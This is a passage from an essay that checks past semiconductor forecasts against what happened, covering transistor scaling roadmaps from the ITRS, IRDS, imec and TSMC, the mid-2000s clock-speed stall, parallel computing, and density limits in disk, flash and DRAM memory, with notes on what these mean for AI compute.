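High-k insulators stopped most of the tunneling but did not stop the drain's field from weakening the gate's control of the channel. Engineers solved that problem by changing the transistor's shape. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers three sides instead of one. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of wires or flat sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. Better control also means the channel needs fewer impurity atoms, which reduces random variation between transistors.

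FinFETs entered production in 2012, according to the 2013 edition of the ITRS. A team had already presented one with a gate shorter than 50 nm in December 1999, two months after The Register's article. Another team presented a wire-shaped transistor with a 5 nm gate in 2004. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) cites both papers. A forecaster in 1999 could have found the next transistor design in the research literature, but not the date when a factory could make it.

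FinFETs lasted longer than expected and their replacement came later, as had happened with immersion lithography and EUV. In 2014 a panelist from the chip designer ARM said that FinFETs looked good to the 10 nm node and might start to reach their limits at 7 nm, though they would still be workable there. TSMC kept using them through its "3 nm" node. According to HPCwire, the last ITRS forecast a move to gate-all-around transistors in about 2019. Samsung made the change in 2022 and TSMC in 2025, with its "2 nm" node.

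Gates in silicon transistors may have a minimum length of about 5 nm. Physics Today's *New transistor created with a 1 nm gate* (2016) gives that figure and reports a laboratory transistor with a shorter gate, made using molybdenum disulfide for the channel and a carbon nanotube for the gate. The 5 nm limit is therefore specific to silicon. Commercial gates are still much longer than 5 nm, and other parts of the transistor have stopped shrinking before gates reached that limit.

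### The roadmaps' end dates

The 2013 ITRS forecast that transistor gates would keep getting shorter. The last edition, two years later, forecast that they would stop at about 10 nm, in 2020 according to Semiconductor Digest and in 2021 according to SemiWiki, a website for chip engineers. Headlines followed, such as MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). Even this seemingly pessimistic forecast gave numbers that were too optimistic.

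*Lithography* (2015), a chapter of the ITRS roadmap, predicted that the half-pitch of the finest wires on a processor would fall from 26 nm in 2015 to 10 nm in 2021 and 6 nm in 2024, then stay there. A 2026 roadmap reported by Wccftech lists a wire pitch of 24 to 26 nm for the "2 nm" node of 2025, or a half-pitch of 12 to 13 nm. It projects a half-pitch of 10 to 11 nm in 2028, seven years later than the ITRS expected.

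The distance between neighboring gates, called the contacted pitch, has a similar history. It has to fit the gate, a metal contact and a spacer on each side of the gate, so shortening the gate alone saves little. An early IRDS white paper predicted that the contacted pitch would stop shrinking around 2024, at 24 nm, because there would be no room left for the contact (Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*). The pitch has nearly stopped shrinking, but at about twice that value. It was 45 nm on TSMC's "3 nm" node of 2023 and is 50 nm on Intel's newest process, 18A, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

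The 2022 IRDS roadmap expected ground rules, the smallest dimensions a designer may use, to stop shrinking around 2028. It's too early to judge that date, but a later edition has already postponed the 8 nm half-pitch expected in 2028 to 2033, with 7 nm following in 2034. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a retrospective on an earlier forecast of AI hardware, quotes the roadmap's explanation that better circuit layouts and packaging have made finer pitches less necessary. The retrospective leaves open whether the delay means a plateau or that easier improvements are available.

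The end date moved later because progress toward it slowed, so the wires in any given year, including 2030, will be coarser than the 2022 edition forecast. Imec's planned transistor dimensions have also grown. For the "2 nm" node, SemiWiki described an early plan with a contacted pitch of 40 to 44 nm. Samavedam's later slides, *Innovations to Enable Future Logic*, gave 42 to 45 nm, and the 2026 roadmap gives 48 nm. By contrast, Burn Lin's estimates of the smallest features light could print shrank over the years.

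Printing small features is no longer the main obstacle to shrinking transistors. IRDS's *Lithography* (2020) marked nearly every line width on the roadmap as one manufacturers knew how to make by exposing a layer twice with EUV, an approach it called "a question of cost, not feasibility." The exceptions were the finest memory chips of the 2030s and the finest processor wires from 2028 onward.

### How density rises when pitches stall

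The last ITRS was wrong about how chips would become denser after 2020. Semiconductor Digest took it to mean that stacking transistors would be the only way to fit more of them on a chip. Chips have become denser since then with transistors still side by side, because designers made the circuit blocks shorter.

Engineers build logic circuits from standard cells, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple function. A cell's height is the number of wires that fit across it times their pitch, and its width is a multiple of the contacted pitch. Designers have reduced the height by using fewer fins per transistor and fewer wires per cell. TechInsights' *We will see a clear scaling trend delay in Logic 3nm?* credits this technique with offsetting other delays in scaling, though the memory cells on the same chips can't use it and have almost stopped shrinking.

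Imec's 2026 roadmap relies heavily on shorter cells. Its labels count in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometer, so A14 stands for 1.4 nm. Multiplying pitch by height gives a rough measure of the area a cell needs:

| Node | Year | Contacted pitch | Cell height | Logic density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2025 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
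| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

Under this roadmap, density takes more than seven years to double, and more than four-fifths of the gain, on a logarithmic scale, comes from shorter cells. This source of gains is finite, like the "cleverness" Moore saw running out in 1975. The roadmap shortens cells from six wire tracks to three, and from the A7 node onward it relies on stacking the two types of transistor.

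Stacking may also come late. An earlier analysis on SemiWiki expected it around 2029, four years before imec's current date, and therefore projected 757 million transistors per square millimeter by 2034. IRDS's *Lithography* (2023) warns that stacking adds many critical layers, so defects per EUV layer would have to fall about tenfold with each node, many times faster than they do now.

Node names do not give a transistor's physical dimensions. By 2016, the gates in phone chips sold as 16 or 14 nm were about 34 nm long, according to SemiWiki. The names are also unreliable for comparing companies, since Intel's 18A, nominally 1.8 nm, has a wider contacted gate pitch than TSMC's "3 nm". They also overstate the rate of progress. Shrinking lengths from 2 to 1.4 nm would double the density, but imec's dimensions for N2 and A14 give a gain of 22%.

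### TSMC's roadmap in 2026

TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, and its own figures are close to imec's. The next table compares the gain that each label would imply if it were a length with the gain that TSMC states, as listed in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026):

| New node | Compared with | Volume production | Density gain implied by the label | Density gain stated by TSMC |
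|---|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | N2P | 2027 | 1.56× | 1.07–1.10× (whole chip) |
| A14 | N2 | 2028 | 2.04× | 1.23× (logic), 1.2× (whole chip) |
| A13 | A14 | 2029 | 1.16× | 1.06× (logic) |
| A12 | A16 | 2029 | 1.78× | no figure given |

A13 is A14 printed at 97% of its length and width, which TSMC (2026) says saves 6% of the area. A16 and A12 are for AI and other high-performance chips, and they deliver power through wires on the back of the silicon, which frees space on the front.

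TSMC plans to increase logic density by a factor of 1.23 in the three years from N2 to A14, a rate at which density doubles about every ten years. The last ITRS has a reputation for announcing the end of shrinking, but its *More Moore* report (2015) set much higher targets of at least 50% less area, 30% more speed at the same energy and 50% less energy per switching operation for each new node, every two to three years. TSMC plans for A14 to offer 19% less area for logic, with either 10 to 15% more speed at the same power or 25 to 30% less power at the same speed.

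New nodes are also arriving less often. According to Tom's Hardware, chipmakers used to introduce a new generation every couple of years and now do so about every three, with smaller annual improvements in between. John Hennessy, a computer architect at Stanford, also said in a January 2026 talk that the intervals are lengthening. TSMC has moved A16 from 2026 to 2027 on its roadmap, although a TSMC executive said that the process would be ready in 2026 and that the date of volume production depended on customers.

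In July 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that developing a process node and bringing it to high-volume manufacturing now takes five to seven years (TrendForce, *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target*, 2026). Any node that will produce large numbers of AI chips before about 2031 is therefore probably already in development. A surprise in transistor technology could still delay those chips, but it is unlikely to make them much denser than planned.

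At the pace of A14, logic density grows about 7% a year. Epoch AI estimated that the chips used in the largest training runs since 2018 got 41% faster each year, so density gains at A14's pace would account for only about a fifth of such growth on a logarithmic scale. Putting more silicon in each package can provide some of the rest. TSMC now makes packages 5.5 times the size of the largest single chip and plans to reach 14 times by 2028. That would increase area 2.5-fold over roughly the period in which A14 adds 23% to density. But customers have to pay for the extra silicon, whereas increases in density used to make each transistor cheaper.

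## Clock speed and the stall of the mid-2000s

For about thirty years, chips got faster as they got denser. A processor works in step with a clock signal, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second (1 GHz is a billion). Clock speeds on Intel's leading processors rose about 50-fold in the 1990s, then almost stopped rising in 2004. Several engineers had publicly described the cause three years earlier. Yet forecasts from the same period, some by these engineers, put future clock speeds at 10 to 30 GHz, which no mass-market processor has reached.

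### Dennard's scaling rules

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how a transistor behaves if engineers divide all its dimensions and its voltage by the same factor *k*. Its capacitance *C*, which measures how much charge it takes to switch the transistor, also falls by *k*. The transistor switches *k* times as fast, so the clock frequency *f* can rise by *k*. The power it uses is then

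power per transistor ∝ C × V² × f = (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

The transistor's area also falls by a factor of *k*², so power per unit of area stays the same. Each new node typically had a *k* of about 1.4, so a manufacturer could fit twice as many transistors on a chip of the same size and run them 40% faster without producing more heat.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law depended on the Dennard scaling rules, because a chip with ever more transistors would otherwise melt. This argument holds only if all the transistors keep switching at ever higher speeds. Transistor counts kept rising after the rules failed, largely because designers stopped raising clock speeds.

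### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through because some electrons have enough heat energy to cross the barrier between source and drain. At room temperature, cutting this leakage to a tenth requires raising the threshold by at least 60 millivolts, and real transistors usually need 70 to 100. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 volts therefore multiplies the leakage by 1,000 if each tenfold change takes 100 millivolts, and by 100,000 if it takes 60. The 60-millivolt minimum depends on temperature, not transistor size, so shrinking the transistor does not reduce it. Dennard's team noted in 1974 that this part of the transistor's behavior would not scale.

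While threshold voltages were high, engineers could keep lowering them because the leakage was too small to matter. By the early 2000s, with transistors below 100 nm, they no longer could. The supply voltage stopped falling too, because a transistor switches slowly unless its supply voltage is well above its threshold. According to IEEE Spectrum, it then became very difficult to shrink a transistor without losing speed or using more power.

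Suppose the voltage stays fixed while everything else follows Dennard's rules. Power per transistor no longer falls, because the lower capacitance and the higher frequency cancel out:

(1/k) × 1 × k = 1

If each transistor uses the same power but takes up half the area, power per unit of area doubles with every node. A 100-watt chip would become a 3,200-watt chip of the same size after five nodes. To keep the heat constant, designers would have to slow the clock by about 30% per node or leave much of the chip idle.

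Power density was rising even before the voltage got stuck. According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), a chapter of the industry roadmap, each generation had cut the voltage to 0.85 of its previous value instead of the ideal 0.7, and had doubled the clock instead of raising it 1.4-fold. Putting those figures into the formula gives

0.7 × 0.85² × 2 / 0.5 ≈ 2

so power density was already doubling with each generation. On a logarithmic scale, about half of that increase came from the voltage and half from designers pushing the clock faster than Dennard's rules allowed.

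### Forecasts of 10 to 30 GHz

The fastest Pentium 4 ran at 1.5 GHz when Intel launched the chip in late 2000. In a press release that December, Intel said it expected 10 GHz processors within five to ten years (reposted by Miller, 2000, as *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor*). The following June, Intel (2001) announced transistors that would allow "speeds approaching 20 gigahertz" in about 2007. By December 2001, the forecast for 2007 was 20 to 25 GHz, according to Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001).

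Intel also made a nearer-term prediction about the Pentium 4, which it was already selling. Grevstad (2001), in *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*, reported an executive saying that the design would reach 10 GHz during its lifetime. Outside Intel, AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* called 8 to 10 GHz within five years realistic, and The New York Times (February 2002) expected the growth in desktop performance to accelerate.

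In 1989, Intel engineers predicted that the processor of 2000 would run at more than 250 MHz, which turned out to be too low by a factor of six. That error made the company bolder in its forecasts. Patrick Gelsinger, the lead author of the 1989 forecast, recalled it at a chip design conference in 2001. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001), he predicted that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors, run at 20 to 30 GHz and perform more than a trillion operations per second.

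| Forecast | Predicted clock | Target year | Fastest Intel desktop chips in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 1989 | over 0.25 GHz | 2000 | 1.5 GHz |
| Intel, December 2000 | 10 GHz | 2005–2010 | under 4 GHz |
| Gelsinger, February 2001 | 20–30 GHz | 2010 | under 4 GHz |
| Intel, June 2001 | nearly 20 GHz | 2007 | under 4 GHz |
| ITRS, 2001 | 6.7 GHz | 2007 | under 4 GHz |
| ITRS, 2001 | 28.8 GHz | 2016 | under 4.5 GHz |

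Intel's forecasts about manufacturing were much better. In June 2001 it said its 45 nm process would be in production in about 2007, with a new insulator in the transistors, and both arrived on time. Intel (2007) presented the process as a way to make processors with several cores, each a complete processor. The new insulator could not change the 60-millivolt rule, so voltage and clock speed stayed roughly where they were.

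### How the roadmap arrived at 28.8 GHz

Readers can repeat the calculation behind the clock speeds in ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001). According to its *System Drivers* chapter, clock speed had doubled each generation because transistors became 1.4 times as fast and designers gained another factor of 1.4 by dividing the processor's work into shorter steps, with fewer logic gates to pass through between ticks.

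The second source had nearly run out. A tick lasted as long as 32 standard gate delays at the 180 nm node and 26 at 130 nm. The chapter put the practical minimum at about 16, because a processor needs roughly that long to add two numbers or read from its nearest memory. From the 90 nm node on, the clock could therefore speed up only as fast as the transistors did. A standard gate delay is about 14 times the transistor's own switching delay, τ, which gives

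clock speed = 1 / (16 × 14 × τ)

*ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002), a slide deck by the chair of the roadmap's design group, lists τ as 0.66 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for 2007 and 0.16 for 2016. With these values, the formula gives clock speeds of 6.8 and 27.9 GHz, within 3% of the published figures.

The formula does not include power. The planners aimed to keep transistor speed rising at its historical rate of 17% a year, and they accepted the leakage that followed. In Kahng's table, the threshold voltage of high-performance transistors falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.003 volts in 2016, while their leakage rises a thousandfold, close to the largest increase that the 60-millivolt rule allows for such a drop. A transistor with such a low threshold hardly turns off. Elsewhere in *System Drivers*, the planners warned that processors built in the existing way would exceed the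 power limits of their packages more than 20-fold by the end of the roadmap, but the clock forecast did not take this into account.

In the roadmap's defense, its figures were partly targets for suppliers, and Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in producing it. But others used the figures as predictions. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart in Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book on the coming of superhuman AI, extends the historical record to 2016 using clock speeds from the roadmap's 2002 update.

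The industry also had a much better forecast. A scenario from the roadmap's 2000 update, which Kahng plots for comparison, assumed that clock speed would grow only through shorter transistor gates. It projected 3.4 GHz in 2011 and 4.8 GHz in 2014, close to the speeds of chips Intel sold in those years. Some of that accuracy was luck, because the scenario had clock speeds rising slowly from 1999 onward, while actual speeds rose rapidly until 2004 and then stayed nearly flat.

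The roadmap's planners were slow to lower their clock-speed forecasts. The 2005 edition still projected that clock speed would grow 17% a year through 2022. The 2007 edition cut the rate to about 8% a year, starting from 4.7 GHz, and was the first to include the limit on power among its reasons for slower growth. Even at that rate, clock speed would have reached about 15 GHz in 2022, when the fastest desktop chips ran at less than 6 GHz. The 2011 edition lowered the rate again, to 4%, though it also changed how it measured clock speed.

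### The warnings about heat

Gelsinger's 2001 talk is famous for a different forecast, that with current design methods "by 2010 we'll have thermal densities that are greater than a nuclear reactor" (IT World Canada, *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*). The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001) reported that he expected thermal densities to match the surface of the sun by 2015. Chip designers from Sun Microsystems and IBM made fun of the warning at the same conference, according to The Register's *Chip designers vow to cool overheating Gelsinger* (2001), although Sun's engineers spent much of their own talk on how they had kept power down.

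His written paper doesn't mention a reactor but makes the same argument with trend lines. If transistor counts and clock speeds kept doubling every two years while voltage barely fell, chips would use too much power to be practical. He concluded that "business as usual" would not work and suggested putting several processors on one chip. He was right about the power problem and the solution, but the clock speed forecast in the same paper was wrong by a factor of at least five.

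Others in the industry gave similar warnings. Corcoran (2001) reported that without a rethink of chip design, the most powerful processors could draw more than 1,000 watts by 2004. That November, Gerald Marcyk, Intel's head of components research, called power and heat "the biggest issues for this decade" (Intel, 2001). But he expected new transistors to solve the problem, and his goal was ten times the speed with no increase in power. In a 2002 talk, *A VLSI System Perspective for Microprocessors Beyond 100 nm*, his colleague Borkar said that performance at any cost would "not be an option."

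These forecasts described what would happen if designers changed nothing, and none of them said that clock speeds would stop rising near 4 GHz. Engineers also had reason to expect they could get past the power problem. *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*, a 2005 Hot Chips keynote, called power challenges "neither new nor fundamental" and pointed out that Moore had asked in 1965 whether anyone could remove the heat from tens of thousands of components. Chipmakers had escaped an earlier power limit in the 1980s by moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses very little power except when it switches, but no comparable replacement was ready in the 2000s.

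### The stall

In May 2004 Intel canceled Tejas, its next Pentium 4 design, along with the matching server chip. In October it dropped a planned 4 GHz version of the existing Pentium 4, which never got beyond 3.8 GHz. bit-tech's *Marketing blunders of our time* blames the chip's "terrible heat problems" on its very long pipeline, the series of short steps that had made the high clock speeds possible.

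Between the two cancellations, an Intel executive told developers that dual-core and multi-core processors were an "inflection point" for the industry (Intel's *Keynote Transcript*). Intel's main competitor, AMD, had run into the same limit. In the talk *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, AMD engineer Naffziger (2006) showed that frequencies had leveled off below 4 GHz and named power limits as one cause.

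Clock speeds have since risen slowly. In 2024 Intel sold a desktop chip that could run one or two of its cores at 6.2 GHz for short periods. This amounts to growth of about 2.5% a year over two decades, compared with 41% a year when clock speeds doubled every two years.

### Physics or the price of cooling

The stall had a physical cause and a commercial one. At room temperature, the 60-millivolt rule physically limits any transistor that controls current by raising and lowering a barrier to electrons. It keeps the voltage near 1 volt, which sets how much heat a chip gives off at a given clock speed. The acceptable amount of heat depends on the buyer. The 2001 roadmap defined its limit as what "cost-effective packaging" could handle, about 50 watts per square centimeter with a fan. According to the 2007 edition, manufacturers had settled on about 120 watts per processor because of packaging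 and cooling costs and the risk of failures.

In 2023 enthusiasts used liquid helium cooling to push an Intel desktop chip just past 9 GHz. That method is impractical for office computers, but the result shows that cost set the ceiling near 4 GHz. It also suggests that no amount of money would have achieved the forecast speeds of 20 to 30 GHz, at least with transistors like today's.

AI developers pay for cooling. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip introduced in 2024, draws about 1,000 watts, a figure that seemed absurd in 2001. Its clock runs at only about 2 GHz because its designers used the power to run more arithmetic units instead of faster ones.

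### Many slow processors instead of one fast one

Two cores can do the work of one on much less power. If each runs at half the frequency and half the voltage, the formula from Dennard's rules gives

2 × C × (V/2)² × (f/2) = ¼ × C × V² × f

which is the fourfold saving that ITRS cited in 2001. But leakage prevents designers from halving the voltage. If they can lower it by only 20%, the two cores use 64% as much power as the single one. So the obstacle that stopped the clock also reduced the gain from the alternative.

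Chip area was another reason to use more cores. Gelsinger cited Pollack's rule, an Intel colleague's observation that a new processor design with twice the area of the old one delivers only about 1.4 times the performance. Two copies of the old design fit in the same area and deliver up to twice the performance if the work can be divided between them.

Graphics processors took this much further. Each dot on a screen needs roughly the same calculation as its neighbors and few need to wait for each other, so designers could fill a chip with hundreds of simple arithmetic units. AMD's Radeon HD 4850 of 2008 had 800 units, each able to do two operations per tick, and a clock of 625 MHz:

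800 × 2 × 625 million = 1 trillion operations per second

The graphics chip also had nearly a billion transistors, so two of Gelsinger's three predictions for 2010 came true about two years early. Its clock, however, was 32 times slower than the lowest speed he predicted.

Specialization also helped. ITRS noted that circuits built for a single task could do up to 10,000 times as many operations per unit of energy as a general-purpose processor, and expected them to compete with ordinary cores for space on the chip. AI processors now devote much of their area to such circuits, which mostly multiply and add.

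### What parallel chips cannot speed up

A faster clock speeds up every program without any changes to the software. More cores help only with work that can be split up, and programmers have to do the splitting. If a fraction *p* of a program can run on *n* cores at once and the rest has to run on one, the program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Amdahl's law says that the part of a program that can't run in parallel limits how much extra cores can speed it up. A program that is 90% parallel runs 5.3 times as fast on ten cores as on one, and could never run more than ten times as fast however many cores it had. A clock ten times as fast would have made the whole program ten times as fast, as long as memory kept up. The stall therefore most hurt people whose programs had long chains of dependent steps. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) has a chapter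 titled "Power Is Now Limiting Growth in Computing Performance".

Neural networks are unusually well suited to parallel hardware. Most of their arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two 10,000-by-10,000 matrices produces 100 million results, and a chip can calculate each one without waiting for any other. During training, developers also split many examples among thousands of chips and process them at the same time. Training compute is measured in total operations, so the end of rising clock speeds undermined forecasts of it far less than forecasts of a single processor's speed.

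Some AI work still has to happen in order. During training, each update to a network starts from the result of the previous one, and beyond a certain point, processing more examples per update barely reduces the number of updates needed. A language model usually writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Adding chips speeds up each token only until the chips spend most of their time passing data to one another. More chips can therefore let an operator serve many more users at once, but they do much less to speed up a single long chain of reasoning.

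## Memory and storage limits

A processor can only work on data that has reached it, so memory can limit a computer's performance even as its arithmetic gets faster. Computers combine several kinds of memory because the fastest kinds are too expensive to hold everything. SRAM sits on the processor chip, mostly in caches, which are small stores of recently used data. DRAM, on separate chips, is the main memory. Flash and hard disks are slower and cheaper per bit, and keep their data when the power is off.

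Engineers have predicted limits for all four, with very different results. The table compares recent growth in density, the number of bits per unit of area. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) gives the flash and disk figures, and the other two are calculated from densities in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*. For comparison, a density that doubled every two years would grow 41% a year.

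| Memory | What holds a bit | Density growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM | A loop of transistors | about 4% (2020–2025) |
| DRAM | Charge on a capacitor | about 7% (recent years) |
| Hard disk | A patch of magnetic grains | 8.5% (2012–2025) |
| Flash | Electrons trapped in a transistor | 31% (2012–2025) |

### Hard disks and the superparamagnetic limit

A hard disk stores each bit in a patch of tiny magnetic grains. The head can read a patch more clearly when it has more grains, so manufacturers shrank the grains to fit more bits on a disk. *Advanced magnetic recording media for high-density data storage* (Fullerton, Margulies and colleagues, 2001) compares disks made for 10 gigabits per square inch, which had grains about 13 nm across, to a demonstration at IBM that reached 35 gigabits per square inch with 8.5 nm grains.

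If a grain is too small, the heat of its surroundings can flip its magnetization. To keep data for more than five years, a disk needs grains that satisfy

K × V > 55 × k_B × T

where *K* measures how strongly the material resists a change of direction, *V* is the volume of the grain, and *k_B* × *T* is the typical thermal energy at temperature *T*. The time before a grain flips depends exponentially on the ratio of the two energies. A grain with a ratio of 40 flips about 3 million times sooner than one with a ratio of 55. The density at which grains become too small to hold data is called the superparamagnetic limit.

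Designers can compensate for a smaller *V* with a material that has a larger *K*, but then the head must apply a stronger magnetic field to write. Charap, Lu and He (1997), in *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, simulated disks under the field strengths that heads of the time could supply. They projected an upper bound of about 36 gigabits per square inch for longitudinal recording, in which the magnetization lies in the plane of the disk. Later papers sometimes round this figure to 40.

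Earlier forecasts of a limit had already proved wrong. *The Future of Data Storage*, a section of a computer architecture textbook, describes a belief in the 1970s that disk density would stop increasing at about 2 megabytes (0.016 gigabits) per square inch. Frey and Sun observe that the projected limit has grown exponentially.

Even longitudinal recording exceeded the 1997 bound. IBM made disks with two layers magnetized in opposite directions, separated by a layer of ruthenium three atoms thick. The magnetic layers partly canceled each other, so the disk acted like a thin magnetic film when read, while the grains stayed thick enough to resist heat. Longitudinal disks passed 50 gigabits per square inch in products and 100 in the laboratory, according to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *Assault on Storage Density of 1 Terabit per Square Inch and Beyond*.

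In 2005 Toshiba released the first disks with perpendicular recording, at 133 gigabits per square inch. The magnetization in these disks points up or down, and a soft magnetic layer underneath strengthens the head's field enough to write materials with a larger *K*. The next method, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), briefly heats the surface to more than 400 °C, which makes it easier to magnetize during writing (heise online's *Seagate Mozaic 4+*). By 2025 the densest disks on sale held about 2,130 gigabits per square inch, 59 times the 1997 bound. At that density, a bit has room for only about five grains of the size IBM used in 2001.

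The rule about heat is a physical limit, and no disk has broken it. Charap and colleagues combined it with assumptions about heads and recording layers that turned out to apply only to a particular recording method.

### Disks slowed down anyway

Disk density doubled every year in the 1990s but grew more slowly from 2002, according to *Thermally Assisted Magnetic Recording*, a Fujitsu paper. Products were at about 25 gigabits per square inch in September 2001, so growth slowed at roughly the time they reached the supposed superparamagnetic limit. From Toshiba's perpendicular disks of 2005 to the best disks of 2025, density grew about 15% a year, and since 2012 it has grown at little more than half that rate. Someone in 1997 who took the limit as a sign that growth would slow would have made a better forecast than someone who ignored it.

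The fall in disk prices also slowed. *The Medium-Term Prospects for Long-Term Storage Systems* (2016) reports that the cost of a byte on disk had fallen 30 to 40% a year for thirty years. The slowdown began in 2010, a year before floods in Thailand shut disk factories, and by 2014 disk storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied.

Disk makers did not foresee how long new recording technologies would take. A 2008 Seagate roadmap had heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) replacing perpendicular recording in 2009, followed in 2013 by bit-patterned media, which hold each bit on its own magnetic island. By 2016 the industry expected HAMR in 2017 and bit-patterned media in 2021. HAMR drives arrived in 2023, according to the Computer History Museum's *2023* page on the technology, fourteen years after the date in Seagate's roadmap. Bit-patterned media are still a research project.

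Forecasts of density and price were also too optimistic. An industry consortium's 2014 roadmap, described in Guru3D's *HDD roadmap predicts 100TB HDDs by 2025*, projected 10,000 gigabits per square inch by 2025, nearly five times what the best product achieved. In 2009 Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of Seagate, and his student Chang Soo Kim calculated that if progress continued at its pace at the time, a two-disk drive in 2020 would hold more than 14 terabytes and cost about $40, or less than $3 per terabyte (Zyga 2009, *What Comes After Hard Drives?*). Lauhoff and Shahidi put the average price at about $15 per terabyte in 2025.

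Seagate's largest HAMR drives in volume production hold 44 terabytes (Bassani, 2026, *As data grows, Mozaic keeps scaling with it*). In 2023 Seagate planned to have 50-terabyte drives by 2026, but it now expects customers to start testing them in 2027 (Shilov, 2026, *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027*). Its roadmap reaches more than 80 terabytes by 2033, or growth of about 9% a year. The obstacles include the loss of some magnetism and resistance to flipping as grains get smaller (Trantham, 2026, *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era*). Demand is not one of them, since Seagate has already sold most of the drives it will make through 2028.

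### Flash stopped shrinking and started stacking

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra layer, insulated on all sides, that traps electrons. The trapped charge changes the voltage at which the transistor turns on, and the chip reads that voltage to recover the data. One bit per cell requires two distinguishable voltage ranges, two bits require four, and three bits require eight.

StorageMojo (2012) explained that smaller cells trap fewer electrons, so losing a few matters more. Every write and erase also forces electrons through the insulation and damages it.

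For *The Bleak Future of NAND Flash Memory* (2012), Grupp, Davis and Swanson measured 45 flash chips from six manufacturers, with features from 72 down to 25 nm. Each additional bit per cell made writing about four times slower and cut the number of times a cell could be rewritten by a factor of 10 to 20. Each additional bit also increases capacity by a smaller proportion, from 100% for the second bit to 33% for the fourth.

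They then extended the trends to 6.5 nm, the smallest size on the industry roadmap, to project the performance of a solid-state drive with 96 flash chips. Writing to three-bit cells would take more than 2.1 milliseconds, compared with 7 milliseconds for a disk access. They concluded that cost per bit would stagnate for general-purpose business drives.

Their stated maximum capacity is puzzling. They put it at 1.4 terabytes, but their formula multiplies the baseline drive's 320 gigabytes by the increase in bits per cell and the square of the shrinkage:

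320 GB × (3/2) × (34 nm / 6.5 nm)² ≈ 13,000 GB

which is about nine times as much. The measurements and the projected slowdown in writing don't depend on this figure.

Grupp and colleagues noted that some people expected trouble at 12 nm, and flat flash cells stopped shrinking even earlier, at around 15 nm. But in 2013 Samsung began mass-producing flash with 24 layers of cells, and by late 2024 SK hynix was making it with 321. Because capacity now came from adding layers, manufacturers could make each cell larger again, with room for more electrons.

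Flash density rose 31% a year between 2012 and 2025, or about 33-fold. Shrinking flat cells from 25 to 6.5 nm would have raised it only 15-fold. The average price per bit fell 17% a year over the same period, or about 11-fold. That average covers all flash, including the chips in phones, but it's hard to reconcile with stagnation in business drives. But the price had been falling by 40 to 50% a year before 2011, so here too a forecaster who expected slower progress was partly right.

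Stacking kept flash cheap because manufacturers deposit many layers of material and then etch holes through the whole stack, which forms cells in every layer at once. An extra layer therefore costs much less than another chip. Toshiba had described such a design in 2007, so Grupp and colleagues could have considered it, but their model assumed one layer of cells per chip.

Kryder and Kim made a similar error in 2009 when they predicted that flash would reach its technical limits before 2020. They were right about flat cells, and right that disks would still be cheaper in 2020. Even in 2025, flash cost more than four times as much per terabyte as disk.

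### Why a DRAM cell resists shrinking

A DRAM cell has one transistor and one capacitor, a pair of conductors with a thin insulator between them. The capacitor stores the bit as charge. To read it, the transistor connects the capacitor to a long wire shared by many cells, and the voltage on the wire changes by

signal = (V / 2) × C_cell / (C_cell + C_wire)

where *V* is the supply voltage and each *C* is a capacitance. Suppose *V* is 1.1 volts and the wire has four times the capacitance of the cell. The signal is then 110 millivolts. Halving the capacitance of the cell reduces it to 61 millivolts, which is harder to tell from noise, and the smaller charge also leaks away sooner. Manufacturers therefore have to keep the capacitance nearly constant while the rest of the cell shrinks.

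Capacitance increases with the area of the conductors and decreases with the thickness of the insulator. A thinner insulator lets electrons tunnel through, as it did in the transistor gates of the early 2000s. So manufacturers preserve the area by making the capacitor a tall, narrow cylinder, whose wall area is proportional to its diameter times its height. When density doubles, the diameter has to shrink by a factor of 1.4, so the height must grow by the same factor, and the ratio of height to diameter doubles. After several doublings, the cylinder is very hard to etch and liable to lean against its neighbors.

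In the 1980s and 1990s, the capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled about every three years. Density now doubles about once a decade. The slowdown was abrupt, but growth has continued at the slower rate, which is more than *The pace of progress* predicted.

DRAM makers hope to stack many layers of cells in one chip, as flash makers do, by laying the capacitors on their sides. This design, called 3D DRAM, was still a plan in the most recent accounts, though an increasingly firm one. Stacked flash took six years to go from Toshiba's paper to Samsung's factory. DRAM is harder to stack because every layer has to hold capacitors as well as transistors.

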